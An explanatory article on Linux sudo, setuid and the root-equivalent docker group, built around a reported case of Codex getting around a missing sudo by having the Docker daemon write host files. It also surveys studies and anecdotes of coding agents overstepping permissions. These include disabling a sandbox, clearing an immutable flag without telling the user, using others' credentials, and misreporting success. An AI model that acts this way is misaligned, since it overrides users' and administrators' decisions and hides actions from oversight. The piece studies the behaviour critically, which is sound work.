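# AI coding assistants and ways around sudo: what they suggest, and how to tell whether it works

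## What does sudo check, and what counts as a way around it?

Sudo is a program on Linux and similar operating systems that lets a permitted user run a command as the administrator, or as another user, under rules that the administrator sets. Software developers often use it because installing a package for the whole machine, restarting a service or editing a system file usually takes administrator rights. Coding assistants (language-model products that write code or commands) encounter it for the same reason. When sudo denies a command, an assistant can stop and explain what it needs, or it can propose another way to finish the task, as OpenAI's Codex reportedly did to get around a missing sudo. Some of these alternatives are ordinary good practice and others amount to an attack on the machine, and telling them apart takes a little knowledge of what sudo does.

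### Accounts, root and setuid

Linux identifies each user account by a number, the user ID, and every running program (a process) also has a user ID. Each file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits, according to *path_resolution(7)*, a page of the Linux manual. One set applies to the owner, one to members of the file's group and one to everybody else, and each set has three bits, which control reading, writing and executing. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses the process's IDs and the file's permission bits to decide whether to allow access.

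A process that runs with the rights of root, the account with user ID 0, bypasses all kernel permission checks, according to *capabilities(7)*. Root can read anyone's files, replace any program and rewrite the rules that restrict other accounts. Privilege escalation means gaining rights beyond those an account already has, and on Linux the usual goal is root.

When a process starts another, it gives the new process copies of its own user and group IDs, as *credentials(7)* sets out, so whatever a user launches ordinarily has that user's rights and no more. This would make some everyday jobs impossible, such as changing one's own password, which means altering a file that belongs to root. Unix systems solve the problem with the set-user-ID (setuid) bit, a mark on the program file. When a user starts a setuid program, the kernel runs it with the rights of the file's owner. The process then has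 a real user ID, which records who started it, and a different effective user ID, which determines what it may do. The password-changing program can therefore write to the protected file, but only in the ways its programmers built into it.

Sudo is a setuid program owned by root, so it has root's rights from the moment it starts, before it has looked at any rule. Todd C. Miller, its main programmer, lists the error messages that appear when sudo isn't setuid or isn't owned by root in *sudo(8)* (2025), the program's manual page. The only protection is sudo's own code, which decides whether to give a user those rights, so a mistake in that code can give them to the wrong person.

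### One request, from the keyboard to root

Suppose a developer, Maria, types sudo followed by the command that installs a database server. The kernel starts sudo with Maria's real user ID and root's effective one. Sudo uses the real ID to find out whose request this is, and then consults a security policy. The default policy is called sudoers, after the rules file at /etc/sudoers, though an organisation can also keep the rules in a central directory. (Sudo-rs, a separate program compatible with sudo, takes its policy from the same file, according to Debian's *sudoers.5.man*.)

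A rule in that file has the form "who where = (as_whom) what", according to ManKier's *sudoers*, an online copy of the policy's manual page. "Who" is a user or a group. "Where" names machines, since many machines can use the same file. "As whom" is the account the command runs as, root by default, and "what" lists the commands. Administrators can easily write a broader rule than they intend. A rule that names a program without arguments permits that program with any arguments. If several rules match a request, the last one in the file applies, even if an earlier one is more specific.

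Most users must also enter a password. Under its default policy, sudo asks Maria for her own, whereas the older program su asks for the password of the account she wants to become. Her password gives some assurance that she is the person at the keyboard, while the rules determine whether she may install software. The policy requires no password if root makes the request, if the command would run as the same user anyway, or if the administrator has put the tag NOPASSWD on the rule. After a successful entry, sudo does not ask again for five minutes by default, and it keeps a separate record for each terminal. A tool that runs commands for Maria in the terminal where she has just typed her password may therefore not need it again, but a tool that opens its own terminal normally will.

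If the request passes, sudo builds a new, minimal set of environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, which Maria could otherwise use to affect a process running as root). It then starts a new process, sets both its real and effective user IDs to root's, and runs the installer in it. When the installer finishes, sudo exits with the installer's status code. By default, the policy logs both successful and failed attempts, and also emails the administrator if the rules don't list the person who made the attempt.

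The kernel now treats the installer like any other root process. The rules determined whether it could start, but they ordinarily don't restrict what it does afterward. Miller warns in *sudo(8)* that if a user starts a shell through sudo, sudo doesn't check commands typed into that shell against the policy. The same applies to shells opened from inside other programs, including most editors. Sudoers has settings to limit this. NOEXEC stops many programs from launching others, and INTERCEPT checks each launched program against the rules. Both depend on support from the operating system, and an administrator has to enable them.

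"Sudo doesn't work" can describe different situations. The rules may not allow Maria to run the command. They may allow it, but sudo has no terminal from which to read her password, which is common when a tool runs commands in the background. Or the process may have a kernel flag called "no new privileges", which makes the kernel ignore setuid bits, so sudo cannot get root's rights. Miller names containers as the most likely cause of that flag. If only the terminal is missing, Maria can type the command herself. If the flag is set, no password will help. Miller advises checking whether the container can be configured without it, which is sensible for the person responsible for the container. An assistant that removed the flag without being asked would be undoing someone's decision.

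### Why the docker group amounts to root

Sudo checks only the requests that go through it. Other programs may also run as root and accept requests from ordinary users, and Docker is a common one on developers' machines. Docker runs software in containers, which are processes that have their own view of files and the network and that the kernel largely isolates from the rest of the machine. A background service called the Docker daemon creates and manages the containers, and it runs as root in the standard installation. The docker command only sends a request to this daemon through a socket, a special file that programs use to exchange data.

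Root owns the Docker socket by default, so other users need sudo to reach it. The official way to avoid this is for an administrator to add the user to the `docker` group, whose members can open the socket directly. Docker warns in *Linux post-installation steps for Docker Engine* that the `docker` group "grants root-level privileges to the user."

This is because a user can ask the daemon for a container that includes a directory of the host machine. According to Docker's *Docker Engine security*, that directory can be the top of the host's entire file system, which the container can then alter without restriction. Each step is legitimate by itself. The kernel lets Maria open the socket because she belongs to the group. The daemon carries out her request because it is well formed. The kernel then allows the change to the file because the process making it has root's rights. Sudo never runs,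 so it checks no rule, asks for no password and logs nothing. Docker concludes that only trusted users should control the daemon.

Trusting Maria also means trusting her software. Docker notes that permanent membership of the group gives every process in a user's login session access to the socket. That would include a coding tool Maria starts in hers. Docker describes a more cautious arrangement in which the user stays out of the group and enters a group password to open a shell that has access. It says this is not a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user. Such code could alter the user's scripts or shell settings and gain access the next time the user enters the password.

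According to Docker's *Rootless mode*, this mode runs both the daemon and its containers without root privileges, inside a user namespace. A user namespace is a kernel feature that gives a set of processes their own numbering of user IDs, so a process can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. A request to rewrite one of the host's system files should then fail much as it would if Maria tried it directly, because there is no root process to carry it out. (A related setting, userns-remap, also renumbers the IDs inside containers but leaves the daemon running as root.) However, setting up rootless mode does not switch off an existing system-wide daemon. Until someone disables that daemon, the machine is still running Docker as root, and membership of the docker group gives the same access as before.

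### Four answers to a refusal

After sudo refuses Maria's request, the assistant may suggest doing the task without root, using a permission that the administrator granted without realizing what it allowed, exploiting a bug, or loosening the rules for the future. These options differ in what they do to the machine and in who can properly approve them.

Much development work doesn't need root. A programming tool can usually be installed in the user's home directory, where she can already write, and official documentation sometimes recommends this. For people who lack permission to run the system's package manager, Docker offers a script that installs the rootless version's programs in a folder under the home directory. No check blocks this, so it isn't a way around one, and Maria can authorise it herself, subject to her employer's rules on installing software. The result may not be quite what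 she asked for, because other accounts on the machine won't have the tool. An administrator may also still have to supply something. Rootless Docker, for example, depends on two small helper programs that must already be on the host. A downloaded script runs with all of Maria's rights, so she has good reason to check where it comes from.

A misconfiguration route reaches root through rights the administrator granted without seeing what they allow. Say the administrator wanted Maria to change one settings file, and wrote a rule that lets her run a text editor on it as root. Because the editor can open a shell, the rule in effect lets her do anything, and an assistant that notices this could propose installing the database through the editor. Only the administrator can authorise that, and a rule permitting the editor is poor evidence that the administrator agreed to everything an editor makes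 possible. The proper tool for letting Maria change the file is sudoedit, which comes with sudo. It gives her a temporary copy to edit under her own account, then copies the result back. Miller also cautions administrators in *sudo(8)* never to let users run, through sudo, a file they can modify, since whoever can rewrite the program decides what root will execute.

The docker group is harder to classify than the editor. Calling Maria's membership a misconfiguration would be a stretch if the administrator read Docker's warning and knowingly gave her root, but it was a mistake if the administrator only wanted to save her some typing. An assistant inspecting the machine can't tell which happened, because the membership looks the same either way. Even a deliberate grant was presumably meant for building and running containers, so an assistant has good reason to ask before using it to change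 the host's system files.

A vulnerability route depends on a bug in sudo, the kernel or another privileged program. Typically, an old release of sudo has a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software vulnerabilities, and the assistant offers to run published code that exploits it. Maria's wish for a database does not authorise this, and neither does her approval of the command if she does not own the machine. The system's owner can authorise it, normally by commissioning a penetration test, in which security specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses. Outside such a test, the right response to a known flaw is to install the update. The reasons for caution are practical as well as legal. In *LLMs as Hackers*, a study of language models attempting privilege escalation, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2025) describe security experiments as unpredictable and potentially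 destructive, and recommend running them in virtual machines on a network closed to outsiders.

The same paper defines privilege escalation as exploiting "a bug, design flaw, or configuration oversight" to gain access to protected resources, which covers both vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. An earlier interview study by Happe and Cito found that professional penetration testers spend most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure configurations. The testers said they would never search for unknown bugs when escalating privileges, because they don't have time. An assistant can therefore propose either kind of route just by matching the machine it is working on to something already documented.

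Weakening the check for the future is a different sort of act, since it may not exploit anything. The typical example is a new rule with the NOPASSWD tag, which stops sudo from prompting for a password, so the assistant's commands no longer fail. Changing the rules file requires root, so either someone with administrator rights has to add the rule or there must first be some other route to root. The administrator is also the person to authorise it, as a standing decision about the machine, and much depends on how broad the rule is. An example on ManKier waives the password for three named programs on one host. A rule that waives it for every command, added at the end of the file, would override stricter rules above it, because the last match decides. Any process running as Maria could then become root with nobody at the keyboard, even long after the database was set up. Adding her to the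 docker group has a similar lasting effect, but an assistant that suggested this could reasonably claim to be following the official instructions, provided that it also passed on the warning.

On a personal laptop, Maria is the user, administrator and owner, and she can authorise any of the four as long as she understands what she is agreeing to. On a company machine or a shared server, these roles belong to different people, so she may be able to click "approve" on a command she has no authority to approve.

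### Writing a command and running it

It matters a lot whether the assistant can run the commands it suggests. Some assistants only produce text, and the user reads the command and decides whether to paste it into a terminal. A coding agent runs commands itself, reads the results and continues. Happe and colleagues describe security-testing tools of both kinds. In PentestGPT (Deng and colleagues, 2023), a human operator carries out the steps that the language model proposes and has limited room to correct them. In Wintermute, an earlier prototype by Happe and Cito, a program sends the model's commands to the target machine in a loop with no human in between.

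An agent on Maria's computer normally runs as Maria. Its commands run as child processes that inherit her user ID and group memberships, including docker, unless the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools and sets limits) removes some of those rights. If the agent runs sudo in the background, sudo may fail because it has no terminal, and the agent uses the error message in its next attempt. It can then check the account's groups, try something else, and learn within seconds whether that worked.

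This makes an agent's suggestion better informed than a chat assistant's, because the agent has tested it on the actual machine. Maria can ignore a bad route to root that a chat assistant proposes, but an agent that tries the same route may have altered system files before she reads about it, whether or not the attempt reached root. Many products let the user approve each command before it runs, which leaves the decision with her to the extent that she can recognise what the command does. This is fairly easy with a plainly worded sudo request. It is harder with a request to start a container that shares a directory with the host, because that looks like routine development work and often is.

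## What is known about the report that Codex got around a missing sudo?

OpenAI's *Codex manual* describes Codex as a coding agent that can write, review and debug code and automate repetitive development work. At the end of May 2026, someone posted on X that Codex had found a way to manage without sudo on their PC. *Son Luong*, a page on the AI news summary site TraeAI, attributes the post to Son Luong (sluongng on X) and dates its entry 31 May. Much of the discussion took place on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. A user called thunderbong made the submission there under the title *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*, and it had 364 points and 169 comments within six hours.

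The post is hard to find outside X. Copies of the Hacker News thread have the headline and the comments, and an aggregator's copy of thunderbong's submission has an error message where the post should be. The accounts in circulation are second-hand, and none includes a full log of the session, the user's exact request, the permission settings or the version of the model.

The most detailed account is an unsigned article, *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents*. According to the article, Codex was working in the background, without a live terminal. It tried sudo and then run0, a similar program, and the system refused both. Because the user's account belonged to the docker group, Codex could have the Docker daemon start a container that could write to the host's configuration directory. It then used the container to replace a live settings file with a backup copy. When the user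 asked how, Codex reportedly answered that "sudo was unavailable, but I had access to the docker group".

This is technically sound, but the quotation may not be Codex's exact words. The same article quotes a message from GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, about a user who forgot to give it permissions. In thunderbong's thread, a commenter called qingcharles had recalled a Copilot message that said "something like" this, in different words. The article also repeats several other points from the thread, including a complaint about Docker and firewalls and a comparison with a myth about fetching water. The article's author probably took the Copilot line from the thread, reworded it and put it in quotation marks, and may have done the same with Codex's answer.

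The detail about the backup has slightly better support. Another commenter, SonOfLilit, wondered whether the user had asked Codex to "restore the thing from backup". But SonOfLilit had presumably read the same post, so the comment suggests that the post mentioned a backup but can't confirm that the post was true.

### How the accounts differ

Most commenters assumed that the user was already in the docker group. One asked why anyone's login account would be in it, and another answered that people want to be able to start containers without typing a password, and want their tools to be able to as well. If the assumption is right, the user already had root-level access through Docker, and Codex used it.

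Shahin gives a different account in *What Codex's 'sudo workaround' actually means for production agents*, writing that Codex noticed that the docker group is functionally equivalent to root and "added itself". This is hard to believe, because adding an account to a group normally requires root, so Codex would already have needed it. Docker describes a way for non-members to enter the group with a group password, but Shahin mentions no password, and a background process would have had trouble typing one. He was describing a screenshot and most likely misread or misremembered it. A commenter called ashahin, who makes much the same argument in the thread, doesn't mention Codex joining a group.

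The slip matters because Shahin bases a recommendation on it. He is building a product that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, and he argues that Codex would have been stopped if the policy had forbidden it to modify group memberships, install packages or escalate its effective user ID. If the user was already in the group, those prohibitions, read literally, might not have stopped anything. Codex would have left the membership unchanged, installed no package, and kept its own process under the user's ID while the daemon did the privileged work. An effective policy would have to cover what Codex may ask the daemon to do.

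Docker doesn't appear in TraeAI's version. According to its summary, Codex bypassed sudo "by generating scripts or manipulating environment variables". TraeAI gives the length of its source text as 61 characters or words (the Chinese unit can mean either), and the headline alone has 59 characters, so the summary may have been based on little else. Environment variables are a plausible guess, since sudo replaces the user's own with a minimal set, but they don't appear in the fuller accounts. Anyone who saw only this summary would look for a flaw in sudo, whereas in the unsigned article sudo simply refused.

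### Six claims in one headline

Believing the report can mean accepting any of several claims: that the exchange took place, that the user had not allowed what Codex did, that the workaround worked on that PC, that it works on other machines, that the model devised it rather than recalled it, and that agents do this often. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The exchange probably took place in some form. A commenter called EnPissant said nobody had submitted the full log because the report was fake. The complaint about the log is fair, since anyone can edit a screenshot or crop out the user's instructions. But a missing log is weak evidence of forgery. The reported workaround requires only a common setup and a kind of access that Docker warns about, so there is little reason to suspect that someone invented the report.

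It is much harder to say whether the user had allowed it. SonOfLilit pointed out that this depends on the request. If the user had asked Codex to restore a settings file from a backup, replacing the file was the job, and only the method is open to objection. If the user had asked it to debug a problem and Codex decided along the way to overwrite a protected file, it went well beyond the request. The unsigned article describes "a system debugging or automation task", which suggests its author didn't know either.

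"Not having sudo" is also ambiguous. The user's account may have had no sudo rights, or the user may have been able to run sudo with a password while Codex had no terminal in which to enter one. *Granting Sudo or Write Access to Non-Interactive AI Agents on Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the second case as a problem people eventually run into when they let Codex, Claude Code or a similar agent operate a remote server. The second case also seems likelier on a personal PC, because the owner normally has administrator rights. Codex would then have avoided the password prompt, and with it a chance for the user to refuse, but it wouldn't have gained any power that the user lacked.

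A commenter called nialse assumed that Codex was in "yolo mode", slang for letting an agent run commands without asking for approval. Codex's ordinary restrictions make that plausible. According to an analysis that Willison (2025) published, the sandbox of Codex's command-line version let the agent write only to directories the user had approved, and blocked outgoing network connections by default. The limit on writing might not have protected the settings file, because in the unsigned article's version the daemon gives a container access to that file, and the daemon runs outside the sandbox. Whether Codex could send the daemon a request at all matters more. In *How to allow Codex connection to Docker in local environment?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that it couldn't and blamed the sandbox, although a reply blamed the Codex app for not using the user's full shell environment.

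The user in the May report may have loosened the settings, approved a Docker command when Codex asked, or had a version or configuration that let the request through. If the user approved a Docker command without realizing what it could change, then Codex did ask for permission, and the user misunderstood the prompt.

If the user was in the docker group and the daemon ran as root, the route very probably worked. A commenter called kccqzy had used it more than a decade earlier, with a manager's permission, to get sudo rights on a shared server. The only direct evidence from the PC in question is what Codex reportedly said it had done. None of the accounts shows the file before and after, and an agent can report a success that didn't happen.

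Readers don't have to trust the poster that the route works on other machines, because they can check it against Docker's documentation. It should work for any member of the docker group on a standard Linux installation, unless something blocks the agent's requests or Docker runs only in rootless mode. A commenter called ventana said that, as they understood it, Docker on a Mac runs inside a virtual machine, which keeps a container's root user away from the Mac's own files. According to eddythompson80, neither Docker's default installation nor any Linux distribution he knew of adds users to the docker group automatically. But he said he had worked with many senior engineers who saw Docker's instructions for adding users, read the explanation and still didn't understand what joining the group meant.

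Nothing suggests that the model devised the route. Docker's warning about the group is public, and commenters said that the technique had been known since Docker's early days. One of them noted that some tools use it to configure host machines. The model could have learned it in training or found it in documentation during the session, and a full log might help to show which. Codex would still have had to notice that the general fact applied to this PC, which is useful work for an agent but a much smaller achievement than discovering the technique.

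The report describes one case, so it doesn't show how often agents get around a missing sudo. Its 364 points reflect how interesting people found it. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to count all the sessions in which an agent couldn't use sudo, including those in which it stopped and asked for help, which few people post about.

### Other reports of agents seeking access they lacked

The thread contains several similar anecdotes, none with logs. One commenter described almost the same event with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. A container had created files owned by root, and Claude couldn't delete them. Sudo didn't work, so Claude started another container and deleted them from there. If this is accurate, the behaviour isn't peculiar to Codex. It is less clear than in the Codex case that the user hadn't allowed it, though, since the files were by-products of a test the user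 was running.

The other stories in thunderbong's thread don't involve root, and the obstacles vary:

- A commenter called anygivnthursday ran Claude in a virtual machine without permission to push changes to a code repository. Claude found a logged-in session of GitHub's command-line tool and tried that. The attempt failed, because those credentials could only read. The user had deliberately withheld the permission, so this is better evidence than the Codex report that an agent went against a user's wishes.
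- The Copilot message that qingcharles remembered was about files in another folder. Copilot had reportedly changed its own configuration to allow access outside the workspace, and then fetched them. Here the obstacle was a setting in the harness, and the operating system may never have refused anything.
- A commenter called krupan had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to edit files in a directory for which it had no permission, and it made the edits with a general text-processing command. SonOfLilit suggested an explanation: the restriction covered the tool for writing files but not ordinary commands, which could write anywhere the user could. If so, Codex's case differs in an important way, because Gemini never went beyond the rights of the user's account.
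- Someone called lukeschlather had told an agent to write itself a rule about stopping when it lacked permission. A few minutes later, he wrote, it tried to grant itself permission for something and managed to delete the virtual machine it was running on.

Together these stories make it more believable that agents from several companies sometimes look for another route after a refusal, but they can't show how often this happens. People told them in reply to a similar story, so those with matching experiences were more likely to post than those whose agents had stopped when refused.

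A related report by thomas34298, *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, is about how much access Codex has from the start, not about Codex getting around a refusal. He complains that Codex's sandbox doesn't prevent it from reading files outside its current working directory (the "CWD"), even though Codex usually declines if someone asks it directly for a private key. He adds that Codex's developers close issues about this and suggest running it in a container or a virtual machine. The post still helps explain the sudo report, since an agent that can read files across the machine can easily find out which groups its account belongs to.

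*Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) is better documented than the May report and has a clearer result. Researchers working with OpenAI gave Codex a shell inside the television's browser application and the matching firmware source code, and asked whether it could get from there to root. Codex had to examine the live device, narrow down which parts of it an attacker could reach and audit the manufacturer's driver code. It ended with a root shell, meaning a command prompt with root's rights. This is stronger evidence than the May report that the route worked and that the model did more than recall a familiar trick. But the researchers had asked Codex to try to get root, so the case is no evidence that it does so unasked.

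The best-documented case of agents taking access that nobody had given them is a much larger one from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, including roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure. Docker calculates that reviewing them at thirty seconds each would take 147 hours. Docker sells products for containing agents, so it has an interest in the lesson it draws, but OpenAI and outside investigators also published reports on the incident.

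There is little doubt that the attack took place, that it succeeded, and that Hugging Face had not allowed it. A count of actions can't show whether the same methods would work against other companies, how far the agents relied on techniques they already knew, or how often agents behave this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, but those agents had been exchanging messages and files, so they did not decide independently. They were also taking part in a test of hacking ability. A coding agent that meets a password prompt while restoring a settings file is in a very different situation, so the July figures can't be used to estimate what it would do.

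## Why would an assistant look for a way around instead of stopping?

A coding agent works in a loop. A program called the harness sends the user's request to the language model, and the model generates a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it responds again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another command, or when the run reaches a limit on time or steps.

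A permission error enters the assistant's context like any other output, so it doesn't end the loop. It also gives little idea of why the system refused, since it looks the same whether an administrator withheld the right on purpose or forgot to grant it.

### What can follow a refusal

Suppose Maria asks an agent to get her project's tests to pass. An invented session might go like this:

1. The agent runs the tests, which fail because the machine has no database server.
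2. It tries to install one through sudo. Sudo has no terminal from which to read a password, and exits with an error.
3. The harness adds the error to the context, which now contains an unfinished task and a method that failed.
4. The agent checks which groups Maria's account belongs to, and docker is on the list.
5. The agent generates its next step.

At this point the assistant could tell Maria that the tests need a database server and that she can install one by running the sudo command herself. It could also manage without root, by installing the server in her home directory or running it in an ordinary Docker container. Or it could effectively use root, by having the Docker daemon start a container that can write to the host's system directories and installing the server that way. Only asking Maria leaves the tests failing for the moment.

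Security researchers saw an agent disable a safeguard that had blocked it. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, a web page contained a hidden command for the agent in Cursor, a code editor, and the agent asked to run it. The user could approve it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox still blocked the command, so the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page instructed it to. The attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, said his team had also seen agents bypass their own safeguards in other work.

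### How often agents overstep

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often an agent looks for another way to get root after sudo refuses it, when it could have asked the user instead.

The closest study is *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which gave twelve models, each in a coding harness, the same 89 command-line tasks under three sets of restrictions. The agent ran as root in the most permissive setting and as an ordinary user with no entry in sudo's rules in the next. The strictest setting also limited the network to approved sites and made most of the file system read-only. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out from the errors.

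On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest rules, agents succeeded in 72.5% of runs as root and 66.9% as ordinary users. They seldom gave up early in either case, stopping early in 2.4% of runs with root and 2.6% without it. Most of the additional failures without root were wrong solutions or runs that ran out of time.

An assistant can carry on without root and without trying to get it. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs in which Codex worked on two of the tasks under the strictest rules. They traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds that an ordinary user is allowed to use, such as building tools from source code. Runs that met a privilege denial averaged 1.4 of them, while runs that met a blocked network address averaged 10.5 denials. This suggests that agents usually dropped a privileged method after a try or two, but the count doesn't show whether a denied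 action was a routine sudo command or an attempt to break in. The agents ran unattended, so they had nobody to ask, and stopping would have meant failing the task.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested what agents do when a file they need to change is read-only. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and continued them with another model playing the user and inventing the output of commands. When the agent tried to change the file, it got an error. It then tried to unlock the file or get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, depending on which model was the agent.

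These figures are very high, but they don't measure privilege escalation. A file's owner can normally make it writable again without root, and many developers would do so without hesitation. Some runs went further. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra found that the file also had a flag that prevents changes regardless of its permissions. It cleared the flag and finished the job without mentioning this to the user. In another, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tried six workarounds.

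Lim and Neo's scenario about a colleague's credentials is closer to seeking root, because the agent would be using someone else's authority. The agent's own login failed, and a colleague's working login was supposed to be in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of 100 runs. This probably understates the tendency, since in some runs the agent never found the file.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, covered a wider range of work and gave the agent a simulated user to consult. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, each task with a permitted way to finish and an open way to overstep. Four models in three harnesses overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent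 to go beyond what they authorised in one of them. Every task was based on a case where an agent had already gone wrong, and everyday work presumably offers fewer chances to overstep.

Comparisons within their benchmark are more useful than the overall rate. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Raising the reasoning effort setting made almost no difference overall, so longer thinking alone seems unlikely to stop agents from overstepping.

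Evidence from real use suggests lower rates. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in a similar share. In some of these cases, agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation. These categories differ from Zhang and colleagues', so the figures aren't directly comparable.

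The companies' own monitoring has also found cases like the one in the Codex report. Lim and Neo cite Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5 getting around a block on git by running it under another name. They also cite OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Anthropic describes such attempts as rare.

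Models differ a good deal in how often they take shortcuts that violate a policy. *Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark of this behavior, reports adjusted rates of 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5. Both models are now out of date, and one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

### What might cause it

An agent can only take a route it knows or can find. Docker's documentation describes what the docker group allows, and security courses teach privilege escalation. Ordinary administration manuals also teach people to improvise. In thunderbong's Hacker News thread, the commenter WesolyKubeczek recalled a Red Hat handbook from 2000 that described knowing several overlapping tools as an essential skill, because an administrator might face a system where even the command for listing files was missing.

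Developers presumably trained their models on a lot of this material, but its effect on workarounds is an inference, because none of these studies compares models trained with and without it. The training would also explain only how an agent knows about a workaround such as the docker group, not why it would use it instead of telling Maria about it and waiting.

The agent may go ahead because its training rewarded finished tasks. Developers often train coding agents using a program that checks whether the task is complete. If the program checks only the result, an agent that oversteps gets the same reward as one that doesn't, while an agent that stops to ask may get nothing. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of overeager behaviour, notes that common tests of coding agents also count runs with out-of-scope side effects as successes.

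One task in Davidovich and colleagues' benchmark was to count the tokens in a dataset, but under the strictest rules the network blocked the download. An agent submitted the exact number anyway, possibly from memory, and passed. *ImpossibleBench* checks for similar behaviour using coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut.

Moonshot has speculated that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 too proactive, according to Lim and Neo. The company knows how it trained the model, so its guess deserves some weight, but a proper test would train otherwise identical models with different rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that, across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, those that completed more tasks didn't overstep more, which counts against a crude version of the idea. However, every task in their study could be completed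 within the rules, so the result doesn't cover cases where overstepping is the only way to finish.

There is direct evidence for the third cause, ambiguity when someone withholds a right without expressly forbidding its use. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions on Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The researchers suspect that an agent given the statement matches its actions to the wording and stops working out the limits for itself. A simpler explanation is that the statement gave the agent information it otherwise lacked.

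Lim and Neo repeated the read-only file scenario with a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to get past the lock in any run, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. Ambiguity can't explain one of those 13 runs, in which Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that the rule was a hard constraint, and then that it needed to work around it.

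Ambiguity also can't explain why an agent that hasn't been told what is allowed goes ahead when it could ask. The explanation would have to be the reward for finishing or something else in the training, and nobody has measured either.

The harness may also contribute, but the evidence is mixed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment of about 7,500 runs in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Zhang and colleagues found only small differences between harnesses, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%, perhaps because the agent could consult the user in all of them.

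A harness can also keep an agent going when it would otherwise have stopped. In some runs of *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness repeatedly prompts the agent to continue. In one run, the user had told Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B not to revoke a security certificate without a particular manager's approval. After the fourth extra prompt, the agent used an emergency option to revoke it. One run doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason for caution when setting an agent to keep trying overnight.

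### Can models tell who is authorised?

Clear information about authority helps only if the model applies it correctly. *SudoBench*, a benchmark from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this in ten leading models, some with open weights. Despite its name, it covers authority in general, not the sudo program. Its 135 pairs of scenarios are set in an invented consulting firm with a fixed list of who may access what. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in authorisation, so the model should comply in one and refuse in the other.

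In some pairs, the right response depends on who is asking, in others on where an instruction came from, and in others on both. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always complies or always refuses scores zero.

Without the authorisation information, every model passed fewer than 16% of the pairs, which is roughly what one should expect. If nothing else reveals the answer, the two halves of a pair look the same to the model. A model that complies with probability *p*, independently each time, then passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 25%.

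Even with the information, the best scores were 67 to 73%, so the strongest models still got at least one half wrong in more than a quarter of the pairs. *SudoBench* points out that current agent software, such as OpenClaw, doesn't give the model this information. An agent that hits a sudo error is in much the same position unless the user or the harness supplies the reason for the refusal.

### Help or overreach?

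Commenters in thunderbong's thread disagreed about whether Codex had done anything wrong. CSMastermind appreciated this kind of help and didn't want anyone to weaken the models, and fooker wanted his agents to exploit whatever they could on his behalf. But causal argued that a security hole is not permission to use it, and expected an agent to pause and check even when the user had turned off its permission prompts. As a compromise, cauch proposed that the agent say it can't do the task as things stand, describe the route it has found, and use it only if the user explicitly agrees.

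The same sudo error can mean that the user forgot to grant a right the job needs, or that they withheld it on purpose, perhaps because other people depend on the machine. An agent usually can't tell which, so a good rule has to work in both cases.

An agent that works around every obstacle suits the forgetful user, at least if it does the job well. But it overrides the cautious user's decision, and if it doesn't report what it did, that user may still believe the restriction works. Even the forgetful user would probably have granted narrower access than control of the whole system through Docker.

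An agent that stops when it lacks a permission is safe for a cautious user, but it is annoying for someone who forgot to grant that permission and may return hours later to find nothing done. It is more annoying if the agent reports only that permission was denied, because the user then has to work out which permission was missing.

The assistant can serve both users by describing the route and asking before it uses it. The forgetful user can grant the right, and the cautious user can say no and learn about an opening they may want to close. The commenter kccqzy did much the same on his employer's server. His manager had forgotten to give him sudo access, so before using the Docker route he asked the manager, who had the authority to decide.

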